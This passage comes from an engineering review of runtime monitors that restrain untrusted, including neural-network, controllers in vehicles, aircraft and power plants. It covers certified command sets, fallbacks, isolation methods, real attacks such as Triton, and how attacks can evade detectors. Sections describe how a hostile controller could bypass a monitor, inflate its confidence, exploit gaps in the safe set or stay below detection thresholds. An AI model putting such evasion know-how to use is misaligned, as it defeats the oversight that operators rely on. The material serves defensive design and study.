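The draft's first theorem makes this exact for a single decision. Over all possible controllers, the highest probability of executing an unsafe proposal equals the probability that the certified set contains an unsafe command. No controller can exceed that probability, because the actuators execute an unsafe proposal only if the monitor admitted it, which means the set contained an unsafe command. A controller that picks an unsafe command whenever the set contains one reaches that probability. *Observation Design for Certified Control Authority* (Wan, Du and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from the same group, accordingly treats a sound set as something the monitor must provide. The draft qualifies the word "necessary", though, because an unsafe command may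 happen to do no harm, so a plant can stay safe even when the set was unsound.

For a whole run, the draft bounds the probability of a safety violation by

Γ + Σεₜ + η

Γ is the probability that the plant's true state is ever outside the range of states the monitor allows for. εₜ is the probability that, at step t, the monitor certifies a command that is not safe for every state in that range. η is the probability that the advance analysis fails, for instance because the fallback does not work as proved. If none of these failures occurs, every executed command is safe for the true state and every use of the fallback succeeds, so the plant stays safe. Adding the probabilities of these failures gives the bound, which has no term for the controller.

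The middle term can make up most of the total. Twenty decisions a second is 72,000 an hour, so an εₜ of one in a million adds 7.2%. If Γ and η are 0.1% each, the total is 7.4%. The draft recommends a deterministic check, such as the vehicle's arithmetic, which makes εₜ zero and reduces the total to 0.2%. Calculating Γ also requires care when the state has many variables. If a monitor has a 95% range for each of 13 variables and their errors are independent, the true state lies within all 13 ranges only 51% of the time.

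Certifying sets is older than the draft. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), one kind of shield gives the learning program a list of all the safe actions at every step, and the toolkit in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does the same with a mask of permitted actions. In a similar approach from formal proof, *Structured Proofs for Adversarial Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) lets an adversary choose the command inside the proof, so the result covers any controller, however complex. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes VeriPhy, which translates a verified model into machine code that checks and corrects an unverified controller's commands, with a proof for each stage of the translation.

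*Safe-visor Architecture for Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhong, Lavaei and colleagues, 2021) guarantees a minimum probability of safety for any controller on plants with random disturbances. *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021), which describes an earlier version, leaves plants whose state is only partly observable to future work. The draft claims to add the combination of such plants with controllers that choose among many proposals.

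### Conditions on the monitor and the fallback

The controller must have no path to the actuators except through the monitor. If it can bypass the monitor with probability p, the probability that an unsafe command reaches the plant is at least p times the probability that the controller sends one. A hostile controller can send one every time, which makes the probability at least p. Stuxnet's pressure attack bypassed the legitimate control program, so even a perfect monitor inside that program would have had no effect.

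The monitor must also run its check even when the controller reports high confidence, because a hostile controller would always report it. Letting the controller's output change the certified set does no harm, however, if it can only remove commands.

*Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (Borquez and Fisac, 2026) uses confidence in a way that meets this condition. Its filter for simulated racing cars becomes stricter when a separate network finds the car's laser scans unfamiliar, and every setting it can choose is safe as long as the filter's model is correct. The cars crashed in 45 of 60 laps without a filter and in none with any of the filters. Borquez and Fisac then made the track more slippery than the model assumed. The cars crashed in 10 of 60 laps with the most permissive setting, but completed all 60 with the adjustable filter. This result depends on confidence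 being low when the car is in danger, which was true in this test because both occurred at sharp corners. A controller that could inflate the confidence score still couldn't get an unsafe command past the filter while the model was correct, but on the slippery track it could get the filter to use the most permissive setting, which allowed crashes.

A fallback is necessary because sometimes none of the controller's proposed actions is safe. Bolla tested this with a filter that predicted each movement using an exact copy of the simulator, a more accurate model than any real robot would have. On one set of tasks, the filter raised the share of episodes without a violation from 70.5% to 94.0%. But in 44% of the decisions where the robot's first choice was unsafe, none of 64 sampled movements was safe. Bolla's fallbacks were two short movements that lifted the arm. Trying only these whenever the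 first choice was unsafe came within 3.5 percentage points of the full filter, so choosing among the controller's other proposals added little. The draft requires a stronger fallback, one that engineers have verified in advance.

The monitor's range of possible states must include the plant's true state under every controller. A fixed limit on sensor error meets this condition if it holds wherever the controller may drive the plant. Error margins calibrated on one controller's past runs, as in conformal prediction, may fail for a new controller that drives the plant into different states.

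### Two states that look the same

Even a perfect computation can't certify a command if the monitor lacks the information to judge it. Suppose the vehicle's radar measures the distance to an obstacle but not which of two lanes it blocks. If the obstacle is in the left lane, steering right is safe. If it is in the right lane, steering right causes a crash. The draft's second theorem limits how well any monitor can handle such a pair of states:

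α + β + δ ≥ 1

- α is the probability, when the right lane is blocked, that the certified set contains an unsafe command.
- β is the probability, when the left lane is blocked, that the monitor leaves "steer right" out of the set although it is safe.
- δ measures how different the two states look to the monitor. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two states give to any one event the monitor could observe. It is 0 if they look identical and 1 if the monitor can always tell them apart.

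The proof compares the two states. When the right lane is blocked, the set contains "steer right" with probability at most α. Switching to the state where the left lane is blocked changes the probability of any event by at most δ, so the set then contains "steer right" with probability at most α + δ. By the definition of β, that probability is 1 − β, so 1 − β ≤ α + δ.

With radar alone, δ is 0. A monitor that tosses a coin has α and β of 50% each, and one that keeps α at 5% must refuse the safe manoeuvre at least 95% of the time. Adding a camera that identifies the blocked lane correctly 80% of the time raises δ to 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. By the theorem, β must then be at least 35% if α is 5%. Monitors cannot always reach this limit, and the best rule for this camera has a β of 80% at that α. With a camera that is right 95% of the time, δ is 0.9 and a monitor can meet the limit exactly, with both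 error rates at 5%.

Wan and colleagues calculate that, for sensors with normally distributed noise and a single safety constraint, both error rates can be as low as 5% only if the closest safe and unsafe states are at least 3.29 standard deviations apart in the combined readings. Repeated readings increase this separation only if the two states differ in something the sensors measure, so more radar readings of distance would not help distinguish states that differ only in lane.

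They also show that a sensor can distinguish two particular states perfectly and still not give the monitor enough information to certify a command. For example, a speedometer distinguishes a slow vehicle on a dry road from a fast one on a wet road. But when it shows a low speed, the road could still be wet, which affects the stopping distance. In their two-variable example, the best way to tell two states apart is to measure only the first variable, but the monitor can't certify the command from those measurements, however many it takes. The best plan for certifying the command devotes 63% of the measurements to the first variable and 37% to the second.

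There are three ways to resolve the ambiguity. One is to exclude one of the states by design, for instance by fencing off the right lane so that nothing can block it. The monitor then needs no reading to rule that state out, but the fence becomes part of the trusted base.

Alternatively, the monitor can certify only commands that are safe in both states. At 60 m and 20 m/s, braking at 4 m/s² stops the vehicle within 50 m whichever lane is blocked. *GUARDIAN* (2026) applies this rule to neural networks that estimate the state from sensor readings. If an attacker can change each reading by only a limited amount, software can compute bounds on the states the vehicle might be in. The filter accepts a command only if it is safe in all of them, and otherwise substitutes a safe one. A better sensor narrows the range of states, so the monitor can certify more commands.

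If the controller proposes only lane changes, the monitor must reject both and hand over to the fallback while at least 40 m remain. At 30 m the vehicle can no longer stop, and the monitor still can't determine which way to steer, so no rule can guarantee safety. The monitor must hand over while the fallback can still recover from every state the monitor has not excluded.

### Constant fallback

If a hostile controller keeps proposing unsafe commands, the safety guarantee still holds, but the vehicle stays stationary. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a robot that avoids every collision by never moving. An attacker who wants to stop a factory or a water supply would count this loss of availability as success.

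*Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) proves that a filter can keep a task achievable at every step under any controller. The controller may still postpone the task indefinitely without triggering the fallback, so guaranteeing completion requires a task description that rules out endless delay.

Training helps if the controller is incompetent rather than malicious. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) cites earlier findings that controllers that do not account for a safety filter may repeatedly attempt unsafe actions. It proves that a controller trained behind a filter that blocks every violation and nothing else approaches the best performance any safe controller could achieve. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also trains the controller behind the same filter that it uses in operation, so that the controller learns to avoid overrides. The proof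 does not fully apply to practical filters, because they also block some safe actions. This training also does not help if an intruder later replaces the controller.

Engineers can guard against a hostile controller by counting refused commands and replacing any controller that causes too many. The replacement takes little work because the safety argument is separate from the controller and does not change. Engineers can also build a fallback that does useful work. Zhong and colleagues point out that in the original Simplex design both controllers performed the same task, one better than the other. Later designs enlarged the recoverable set by using fallbacks that only keep the plant safe. These fallbacks interfere less with a good controller, but the plant does no useful work if the controller is hostile.

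### Harms outside the safe set

The guarantee covers only the harms that engineers wrote into the definition of the safe set. Bolla notes that filters based on geometry do not predict contact forces or what happens to pushed objects. Such a filter could certify a movement that keeps the arm clear of every forbidden region but presses a cup hard enough to break it. A hostile controller would look for these omissions, and it could exploit any of them without violating the guarantee.

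Engineers can add constraints as they discover harms. Wan and colleagues show that if every constraint has its own statistical test and a command must pass them all, adding constraints does not raise the chance of admitting an unsafe command, but it makes the system more likely to refuse a safe one. Hsu and colleagues answer the more general objection that nobody can promise absolute safety. They argue that a guarantee means a specified class of failures will not occur under specified conditions. This is a fair account of what the mathematics provides, but the engineers may not have specified the right failures.

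### Plants that cannot simply stop

The vehicle has an easy fallback because it is safe once it has stopped, at least on an empty road. Stopping on a motorway may not be safe. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent fallback, and a nuclear reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down. Software agents always have a safe default under the safety rules studied in *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), which proves that blocking an action never breaks such a rule.

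For these plants the fallback has to keep acting, and whatever it needs to do so becomes part of the trusted base. The initial safe sequence for the F-16s in the previous section was to circle, which their model allowed them to do forever. A real aircraft runs out of fuel, so the recoverable set must include only states from which it can still reach a runway and land. A hostile controller can also use up fuel by forcing the aircraft to circle. The monitor therefore has to track fuel as part of the state and start the landing while enough remains, even if every command the controller has proposed since the circling is safe.

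## Keeping the monitor independent of what it watches

The guarantees in the last two sections hold only if the monitor and the fallback still work when the controller fails. A single event, such as the loss of a shared power supply, can disable all three. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it is the main reason a second channel adds less protection than it seems to.

Suppose an accident happens only if two channels, such as a controller and a monitor, fail on the same occasion. Each fails once in 1,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion on which the channel has to work. If the failures are independent, both channels fail together once in a million demands. The beta-factor model corrects this figure for shared causes. Let p be each channel's probability of failure and β the fraction of its failures that come from a cause common to both. The probability that both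 fail is then

βp + ((1−β)p)²

The first term covers shared causes and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Both channels fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | once in 1,000,000 demands |
| 0.1% | once in about 500,000 |
| 1% | once in about 91,000 |
| 10% | once in about 9,900 |

With β at 10%, the second channel makes an accident about 10 times less likely, instead of 1,000 times. A third channel hardly helps if the shared causes disable it too. All three would still fail together about once in 10,000 demands, whereas three independent channels would do so once in a billion.

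Engineers estimate β from records of ordinary failures, so it is of little use for judging the risk from attacks. An intruder who can get into both channels can make them fail at the same time, even if they have rarely failed together before.

### What the two channels share

In the vehicle from the earlier sections, the controller and the monitor could share any of the following:

- **Sensors.** If both use the same range sensor, a reading that is 30 m too long misleads both.
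- **Power.** A voltage drop can stop both processors just when the vehicle needs to brake.
- **Clock.** If both compute speed from successive distances, a clock that runs 25% fast turns 20 m/s into 16 m/s. The computed stopping distance falls from 40 m to 25.6 m.
- **Network.** A controller that floods the network can delay the monitor's braking command.
- **Software libraries.** A bug in a common arithmetic library gives both the same wrong answer. Learned models trained on similar data can also make the same mistakes.
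- **Maintenance access.** A technician's laptop that updates both can infect both.
- **Design assumptions.** If both teams assumed braking at 5 m/s², both will be wrong on a wet road, even if they shared no code or hardware.

The monitor's checks must run on time, so a controller that can slow the monitor can break the guarantee without changing the monitor's code.

### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

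The 737 MAX had an automatic function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the wing met the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one on each flight. Indonesia's accident investigators found that the sensor in use on Lion Air flight 610, a recently installed replacement, read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, and the aircraft crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people. A false reading from one sensor also activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed in March 2019 and killed 157.

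In its safety assessment, Boeing relied on the pilots as a second safeguard, assuming they would recognise and counter an unwanted MCAS command. The US National Transportation Safety Board criticised this assumption in 2019, noting that the false angle also triggered a stall warning and airspeed and altitude alerts, which Boeing had not simulated when it tested how pilots would respond. The sensor that activated MCAS therefore also made it harder for the pilots to work out what was wrong.

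Boeing's revised software compares the two sensors' readings and switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. The comparison cannot identify which reading is false, but it is enough to stop MCAS from acting on the false one.

### Attacks that reached protection equipment

In 2017, intruders installed malware called Triton on the safety controllers of an oil refinery. These controllers, from Schneider Electric's Triconex range, are separate from the computers that normally run a process, and shut the process down when its readings become dangerous. Each contains three processors that vote on every output, so one faulty processor cannot cause a wrong decision. But all three run the same program, so the vote does not protect against someone who can replace that program. The intruders did this from a workstation engineers used to program the controllers.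 A key switch on the front should have blocked new programs, but Schneider Electric said it had been left in the programming position.

According to a US indictment unsealed in 2022, the malware was meant to disable the safety system while the system appeared to work normally. Instead it caused a fault, and the safety controllers shut the refinery down twice. The shutdowns led people to discover the malware, so the plant escaped harm partly because the attackers made a mistake.

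Attackers have reached protection equipment again since then. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, Poland's national incident response team, describes coordinated attacks on 29 December 2025. The targets were more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a heat and power plant that supplies almost half a million customers. At the farms, the attackers targeted the substations that connect the farms to the grid. CERT Polska notes that such substations typically have no staff on site and that engineers manage them remotely.

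Help Net Security's *Poland’s energy control systems were breached through exposed VPN access* (2026) reports that attackers compromised both remote-control units and protection relays, which disconnect equipment when they measure a dangerous current or voltage. The attackers got in through internet-facing remote-access devices that accepted logins without a second authentication factor, so the same entry point led to both the controls and the protection. Digital Watch's *CERT Polska reports coordinated cyber sabotage targeting Poland’s energy infrastructure* adds that the attackers disabled relays, although electricity generation and heat supply continued.

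CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed an attack on a second heat and power plant in the same month. The attack route involved a private APN, a closed gateway on a mobile network that keeps equipment off the public internet, and the investigators had not seen attackers use this route before. A plant that relies on a private mobile link as a barrier needs to consider who else can reach that link.

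### Two domains on one chip

Engineers have three main ways to separate a monitor from the controller's computer. The one that needs the least hardware is to run both on a single chip under a hypervisor, a small program that divides the chip's processors, memory and devices between isolated virtual machines. The controller's virtual machine then cannot read or overwrite the monitor's memory, even if an intruder controls its whole operating system. This isolation depends on the hypervisor, so the hypervisor must also be trusted.

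In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) built two systems in which one virtual machine runs a neural-network controller and another runs the monitor and the fallback controller. The second virtual machine also reads the sensors that the monitor and fallback controller need, and sends all commands to the motors. The hypervisor, CLARE, is a commercial product of Accelerat, and three of the seven researchers hold posts and shares in that company.

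The first plant was a pole hinged to the end of a rotating arm, which falls over within moments if the controller fails. The neural network ran under Linux on three processor cores, and the monitor ran on a fourth under a real-time operating system, which is designed to finish tasks on schedule. Every 2 milliseconds, the monitor checked whether the plant was inside an ellipsoid of recoverable states and whether the network's latest command had arrived. It handed control to the fallback when the plant left the ellipsoid, and returned control to the network only when the plant was well inside it, to prevent rapid switching between the two.

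In the test shown, a strong push destabilized the pole while the neural network was in control. The fallback steadied it, and the network then resumed control. The monitor's main calculation took at most 0.4 microseconds in 10,000 samples. The complete exchange with the neural network took between 289 and 3,976 microseconds, so the slowest exchange left only 24 microseconds of the 4,000-microsecond control period. A late command would cause an unnecessary handover to the fallback, but it would not by itself make the system unsafe, because the monitor checks that each command is fresh.

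The monitor followed the Simplex switching rule except that it checked the pole's present state instead of predicting where the next command would take it. In principle, one bad command could therefore push the pole beyond recovery before the monitor reacted. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but they left out the prediction because computing time was limited and the ellipsoid was conservative. They saw no such failure in their experiments.

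The second plant was a wheeled rover in a 20-metre course of laboratory corridors. Its monitor used distances from a lidar (a laser range sensor) to divide the space around the rover into three zones. The fallback limited the speed to 1.5 m/s in the outermost zone and 1 m/s in the middle one. In the innermost zone, the fallback stopped the rover until a person allowed it to continue. The lidar delivered data ten times a second, which set the control period at 100 milliseconds.

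To test the zones, the researchers drove the rover at a wall at about 3 m/s, close to its top speed, and it stopped in time. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within one control period. In a simulated attack, they doubled the neural network's speed commands, raising the maximum command from 1 to 2 m/s. The rover swerved more and entered the outer zones several times, but the fallback limited its speed and it finished the course without a collision.

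This attack tested the speed limits but not the isolation. The researchers sent the doubling factor through a channel they had built for the purpose and did not try to break out of the controller's virtual machine. They concede that it may not count as a proper cyberattack.

The rover's two domains also shared more than the pendulum's did. Both ran the same versions of Ubuntu Linux and the robotics software ROS2, so they could have the same software flaw, although the monitor's domain had no internet connection. Both relied on the same lidar for distances. The corridor was only about 2 m wide, so the researchers made the side zones smaller than full protection at high speed would require. They justified this by noting that the neural network's output never exceeds 1 m/s, but the simulated attack removed that limit. Protection at the sides therefore depended partly on the controller that the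 monitor was supposed to restrain.

### A separate board

*Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* (Jagtap, Abdi and colleagues, 2018) explains that the cores of an ordinary chip are hard to isolate because they share many resources, and a fault in a core with the highest privileges can change the power and clock settings of the whole chip. The risk is lower if only a hypervisor has those privileges. But the chip is still one physical device, and according to the paper, full independence requires two boards.

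In early Simplex designs, the controller, the monitor and the fallback shared a processor and an operating system. The monitor could override bad commands, but an operating system crash stopped it too. System-Level Simplex, which Bak and colleagues presented in 2009, moves the monitor and the fallback to dedicated hardware, so both keep running while the main computer crashes or restarts.

S3A, a later design by Mohan and colleagues, adds intrusion detection. Real-time control software repeats the same tasks predictably, so departures from that pattern can reveal an intruder. Abdi, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, object that such detectors miss some attacks. A missed intrusion matters less in S3A than in a system with only a detector, because the monitor on the separate board can still override dangerous commands.

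The extra board adds weight, cost and power consumption, which is a problem for small drones and robots. It also leaves other parts of the plant shared. Triton's targets were already separate devices, but the intruders reached them through the engineers' programming workstation.

### Restarting into a trusted state

The third method needs only one ordinary computer and a small external timer. Abdi and colleagues restart the computer before an intruder has time to damage the plant. This works because a heavy or slow plant takes time to move from a safe state to an unsafe one, even if the intruder controls every command.

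Each cycle begins with a restart that loads clean software from read-only memory. At first, the computer opens only its connections to the sensors and actuators. While the fallback controller steers the plant, another program calculates how long the plant would stay safe if an intruder had full control. The computer sends this time to the external timer, opens its other connections and starts the main controller. When the time is up, the timer triggers the next restart through the computer's reset pin.

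Let δ be the time until the next restart and R the time that the restart takes. The calculation accepts δ only if three conditions hold:

1. No sequence of commands can take the plant out of the safe set within δ + R.
2. From every state that the plant could have reached by then, the fallback can keep it in the safe set during a fixed recovery period.
3. At the end of that period, the plant is in a region where the fallback is certain to keep it safe from then on.

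The first condition must also cover the restart, because the actuators keep carrying out the last command they received. The second and third prevent the intruder from leaving the plant in a state that is still safe but from which it cannot recover. The fallback stays in control, with the connections closed, until the program finds a δ that satisfies all three conditions.

Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s towards an obstacle 100 m away, it can accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and a restart takes 0.39 s. By the switching formula from the earlier section, an intruder could accelerate for 1.95 s before it was too late to brake. Subtracting the restart leaves 1.56 s for δ. With the obstacle 60 m away, only 0.3 s is left for δ. At 50 m, the intruder could accelerate for only 0.35 s, which is less than the restart takes, so no δ is acceptable and the fallback keeps control.

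The restart timer must be outside the computer because an intruder with full control could cancel any timer inside it. Abdi and colleagues used a simple microcontroller that accepts one restart time after each restart and ignores further messages until the next one. The trusted base also includes the software in read-only memory, the sensors, the actuators and the plant model. That software may contain flaws that let an intruder in, but it must not be malicious from the start.

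The method suits slow plants much better than fast ones. Abdi and colleagues compared a model of a heated warehouse with a laboratory helicopter, a two-rotor machine fixed to a stand:

| | Warehouse | Helicopter |
|---|---|---|
| Longest safe time before a restart | 6,235 s | 1.23 s |
| Duration of a restart | 10 s (assumed) | 0.39 s |
| Share of time the main controller can run | 99.9% | 64.3% |

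The helicopter's controller was then attacked in three ways. One attack killed the main control program at a random moment, and another replaced the sensor readings inside the software. The worst attack, which switched off the rotors, began as soon as the connections opened. The helicopter never hit the surface, but under the worst attack it made no progress on its task because the computer spent most of its time restarting or recovering.

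In the warehouse test, the real controller board managed a simulated building whose temperature had to stay between 20 and 30 °C. The attack turned on both heaters while it was 45 °C outside, and the computer restarted before the room reached 30 °C. Abdi and colleagues don't report how often they repeated these tests, so the method's main support is the proof.

Restarting does not repair the flaw that let the intruder in, so Abdi and colleagues randomise the order in which the computer creates and runs its tasks to make a repeat attack harder. They also consider restarts at fixed intervals for plants that are too fast for the full guarantee. These restarts can reduce the chance of damage, but they can increase it if attacks tend to succeed soon after a restart. If an intruder has a 1% chance of causing damage in each interval, the chance of damage over 100 intervals is about 63%.

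Jagtap and colleagues instead use restarts against accidental faults. A hardware timer restarts their computer if the computer fails to reset it in any control cycle. The fallback's commands must keep the plant safe for one cycle plus the time a restart takes. This design assumes that faults can stop the trusted programs but not alter them. An intruder who had taken over the computer could keep resetting the timer, so the design would not contain the attacks that Abdi and colleagues tested.

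The three methods protect against different shared failures:

| Failure | Hypervisor | Separate board | Scheduled restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder controls the controller's operating system | Contained if the hypervisor holds | Contained | Contained until the next restart |
| Power or clock fault on the controller's chip | Can stop both | Contained if the board has its own supply and clock | Can stop both |
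| False reading from a shared sensor | Misleads both | Misleads both | Misleads both |
| Malicious software installed through maintenance access | Can reach both | Can reach both | Survives if it reaches the read-only memory |

None of the three methods guarantees safety if someone altered the monitor's own chip during manufacture.

### What aviation guidance asks of the monitor

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) sets out an architecture for bounding aircraft functions that engineers cannot fully verify in advance. It replaced *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017), which covered only unmanned aircraft, and was the current edition in spring 2026. The standard requires designers to develop the monitor and the fallback to the assurance level set by the system's safety analysis. The monitor must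 receive assured data, and the fallback's output must be available when the system switches to it.

NASA's *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023) recommends that the conditions that make the controller fail should not disable the monitor or the fallback. It also recommends that designers identify every dependency between the monitor and the controller, and analyse how the monitor itself could create a hazard. The monitor should check that its inputs are valid and trusted, and its level of assurance should match the severity of the worst outcome it is meant to prevent. MCAS, which acted on a single unchecked sensor, would not have met the recommendation on inputs.

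The two documents differ on how much assurance the controller needs. The ASTM standard allows a monitor to bound a function that has not gone through conventional aviation assurance, but warns against using the monitor to make up for a badly designed function. Brat and Pai want the usual assurance of the controller to continue, as a second layer of defence against hazards that appear only when the parts are combined.

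Brat and Pai call their recommendations preliminary. On independence, they ask only that the monitor be separate from the controller "to the extent possible", and they set no limit on the share of failures the monitor and controller may have in common.

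## Checking sensor readings against the physics

A monitor with its own board, power supply and clock still brakes too late if its range sensor reports a false distance. It may detect the false reading if it has a model of the plant, because false readings often contradict earlier readings or the controller's commands.

### Predicting the next reading

The standard detector contains an observer, a program that simulates the plant while the real one runs and uses the sensors to correct the simulation. The simulated state is the state estimate, written x̂. The residual, r, is the difference between a reading and the reading that the estimate predicts. An alarm sounds when the residual exceeds a threshold ν:

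dx̂/dt = Ax̂ + Bu + Kr

r = y − Cx̂

alarm if |r| > ν

The terms Ax̂ + Bu move the estimate according to the model. The term Kr pulls it towards the latest readings, and the observer gain K determines how strongly. A higher gain makes the estimate follow the readings more closely, including their noise, and rely less on the model. The Kalman filter, a common choice, uses the gain that minimises the estimate's average squared error, given the typical size of the random disturbances.

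Suppose the vehicle from the earlier sections gets its distance to a mapped obstacle from satellite positioning, and its speed v from the speedometer. An observer with a gain of 0.5 per second updates the estimated distance d̂ by

dd̂/dt = −v + 0.5r

If d̂ is 4 m too long at startup, the error shrinks to 1.5 m after 2 seconds and to 3 cm after 10. Once the estimate has settled, engineers can switch on an alarm with a threshold of 0.2 m. If an attacker then suddenly adds 30 m to the position reading, the residual jumps to 30 m and the alarm sounds at once.

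### Single readings and running totals

Sensors are noisy and models are approximate, so even a healthy system has residuals, and engineers have to decide how large a residual is suspicious. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, compare two tests. Both convert the residuals of all the sensors into one number,

z = rᵀΣ⁻¹r

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the residuals in normal operation. With one sensor, z is (r/σ)², where σ is the residual's standard deviation. In a healthy system with m sensors, z averages m.

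The chi-squared test judges each reading separately and raises an alarm when z exceeds a threshold. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total S. After each reading it replaces S with

max(0, S + z − b)

and raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold τ. The constant b has to be larger than the average z of a healthy system, because otherwise the total climbs until it causes a false alarm, however high τ is.

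The running total helps detect small, persistent attacks. Suppose an attacker holds a single sensor's residual at 2σ, so that z is always 4. A chi-squared test with a threshold of 9, which corresponds to 3σ, never raises an alarm. A CUSUM test with b = 1.5 and τ = 20 adds 2.5 to its total at every reading and raises an alarm at the ninth. The total doesn't grow if the attacker keeps z at 1.5, so the CUSUM test reduces the largest residual that an attacker can sustain undetected from 3σ to about 1.2σ.

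*Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (Anand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) lists several other tests, including averages over a moving window and averages that give older readings less weight. An attacker who knows which test a detector uses can try to stay just within its limit. Engineers looking for a particular fault can instead test for the pattern it produces. This is risky against attackers, who can choose a different pattern. Murguia and Ruths warn that a detector designed around assumptions about an attack's statistics may miss other attacks.

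### Attacks that leave no trace in the readings

Pasqualetti and colleagues proved what a monitor can detect if its model is exact and there is no noise. They distinguish three kinds of monitor. Static monitors use only the matrix C, while dynamic and active monitors also use A. Both tests above are dynamic in this sense, although Murguia and Ruths call the chi-squared test static because it uses one residual at a time.

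A static monitor cannot detect attacks that act only on the plant, because true readings always match some possible state. It also misses any set of false readings that matches a possible state. A dynamic monitor is much harder to evade, but it still misses some attacks.

In a linear system, the readings during an attack are the sum of those the plant would have produced anyway and the attack's contribution. The attack is undetectable if the same plant without an attack could have produced the same readings from a different starting state. The difference between the two plants' motions is then a motion that the attack sustains. Control theorists call such motions zero dynamics because the readings they produce are zero throughout. An attack is therefore undetectable exactly when it excites only the zero dynamics.

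For example, suppose the vehicle's position sensor has overstated its distance to the obstacle by 30 m since before the monitor started, while its speedometer is accurate. The readings are identical to those of a healthy vehicle that started 30 m further from the obstacle and moved the same way, so no monitor with only these sensors can detect the attack. If the attacker adds the 30 m after the monitor starts, the monitor can detect it, because a real vehicle can't move 30 m instantly.

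Formally, an undetectable attack exists if there is some number s and some non-zero state x such that

(sI − A)x = a

Cx + e = 0

where I is the identity matrix, and a and e are zero in every component that the attacker does not control. In the vehicle example, s is 0, x is a distance 30 m shorter, a is zero and e adds 30 m to the position reading.

The value of s determines how dangerous the hidden motion is. The motion fades if the real part of s is negative and grows if it is positive. In *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012) analyse attacks of this kind that change only the actuator commands. In their discrete-time version, the attack signal is multiplied by a fixed factor at every step. A factor of 0.9 makes the attack die out, while a factor of 1.1 makes it a hundred times larger in 49 steps and eventually drives the plant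 out of the safe set. They note that the attack leaves no trace in the readings only if the plant starts in a state that matches it, and that a large mismatch can reveal the attack.

These attacks remain undetectable when the defender injects a test signal, because the plant's response to the signal adds the same amount to the readings with or without the attack. The attacker doesn't need to know the signal. Test signals do expose some weaker attacks, such as replayed recordings, which the next section covers.

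Identifying the compromised components is harder than detecting the attack. If two different attacks, each on k components, produce the same readings, their difference is an undetectable attack on at most 2k components. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that the converse also holds, so k compromised components can escape identification exactly when some attack on at most 2k components is undetectable. For example, with only two range sensors, an attacker who controls both can shift their readings together without detection, so a monitor cannot always identify a single false sensor. Checking a large plant for this weakness takes a lot of computation. If an attacker might affect any of 30 states and sensors, a thorough check for k = 3 must cover 593,775 combinations of six.

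### A power grid and a water network

Pasqualetti and colleagues applied their theorems to standard models of power grids and a water network. In a grid with three generators, the monitor measures the rotor angle and frequency of the first generator, and the attacker can disturb the grid at two other points. Every path from those two points to the measurements passes through the same variables, so the two disturbances can cancel each other out before they reach the sensors, whatever the grid's parameter values. In a simulation, the second and third generators became unstable while the first generator's readings stayed normal.

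Replacing the frequency measurement with one at a distant point in the grid changed the result. The disturbances then had two separate paths to the sensors. For almost all parameter values, this rules out undetectable attacks if the grid's state at the start of the attack is known. If that state is unknown, some undetectable attacks remain, but in the paper's example the values of s all have negative real parts, so the hidden motions fade.

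Their second grid has 14 nodes, and the attacker falsifies readings without disturbing the grid itself. Four false readings are enough to deceive a static monitor. A dynamic monitor can detect any number of them if the rotor angle reading from one generator is certain to be correct. It can reconstruct the state of the whole grid from how that angle changes over time, then compare every other reading with the result. The monitor then has to trust only that sensor and the model. In practice, model errors and noise would make the reconstruction much less reliable than the theorem suggests.

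Seven sensors monitor pressure in the water network. An attacker who combines two physical changes with one false reading can take water from a reservoir while all seven readings match those of a network operating normally. Adding a flow sensor near the reservoir would force the attacker to falsify its reading too.

Engineers can use such models to decide what to protect first. For each generator in the 14-node grid, Anand and colleagues calculated how many additional actuators an attacker would need to control to attack it without leaving a trace. The number ranges from two to six, so the generator where two are enough is the most exposed.

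### Replay, covert and false-data attacks

The attack terms a and e also describe several attacks that researchers first studied separately. In a replay attack, such as Stuxnet's pressure attack, the attacker records the readings during normal operation and plays them back while disturbing the plant. The disturbance is a, and e is whatever turns the true readings into the recorded ones.

In a covert attack, the attacker changes the commands, uses a model to calculate the effect on the sensor readings, and subtracts that effect from them. For example, an extra acceleration of 2 m/s² for one second makes the vehicle 2 m/s faster and brings it 1 m closer to the obstacle. The attacker takes 2 m/s off the speed reading and adds 1 m to the distance reading, so the readings match the monitor's predictions exactly. But if the vehicle is heavily loaded and gains only 1.8 m/s, the speed reading is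 0.2 m/s too low, which a sensitive monitor might detect.

False-data attacks add a chosen signal to the sensor readings. Some researchers also use the term for attacks that change the commands. In the version that Pasqualetti and colleagues analyse, the plant needs constant correction to stay stable, and the added signal hides a motion that grows by itself. The plant then runs out of control while its readings look normal.

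The attacks require different kinds of access. Teixeira and colleagues compare them by what the attacker has to know, read and change:

| Attack | Knowledge of the model | Signals the attacker reads | Signals the attacker changes |
|---|---|---|---|
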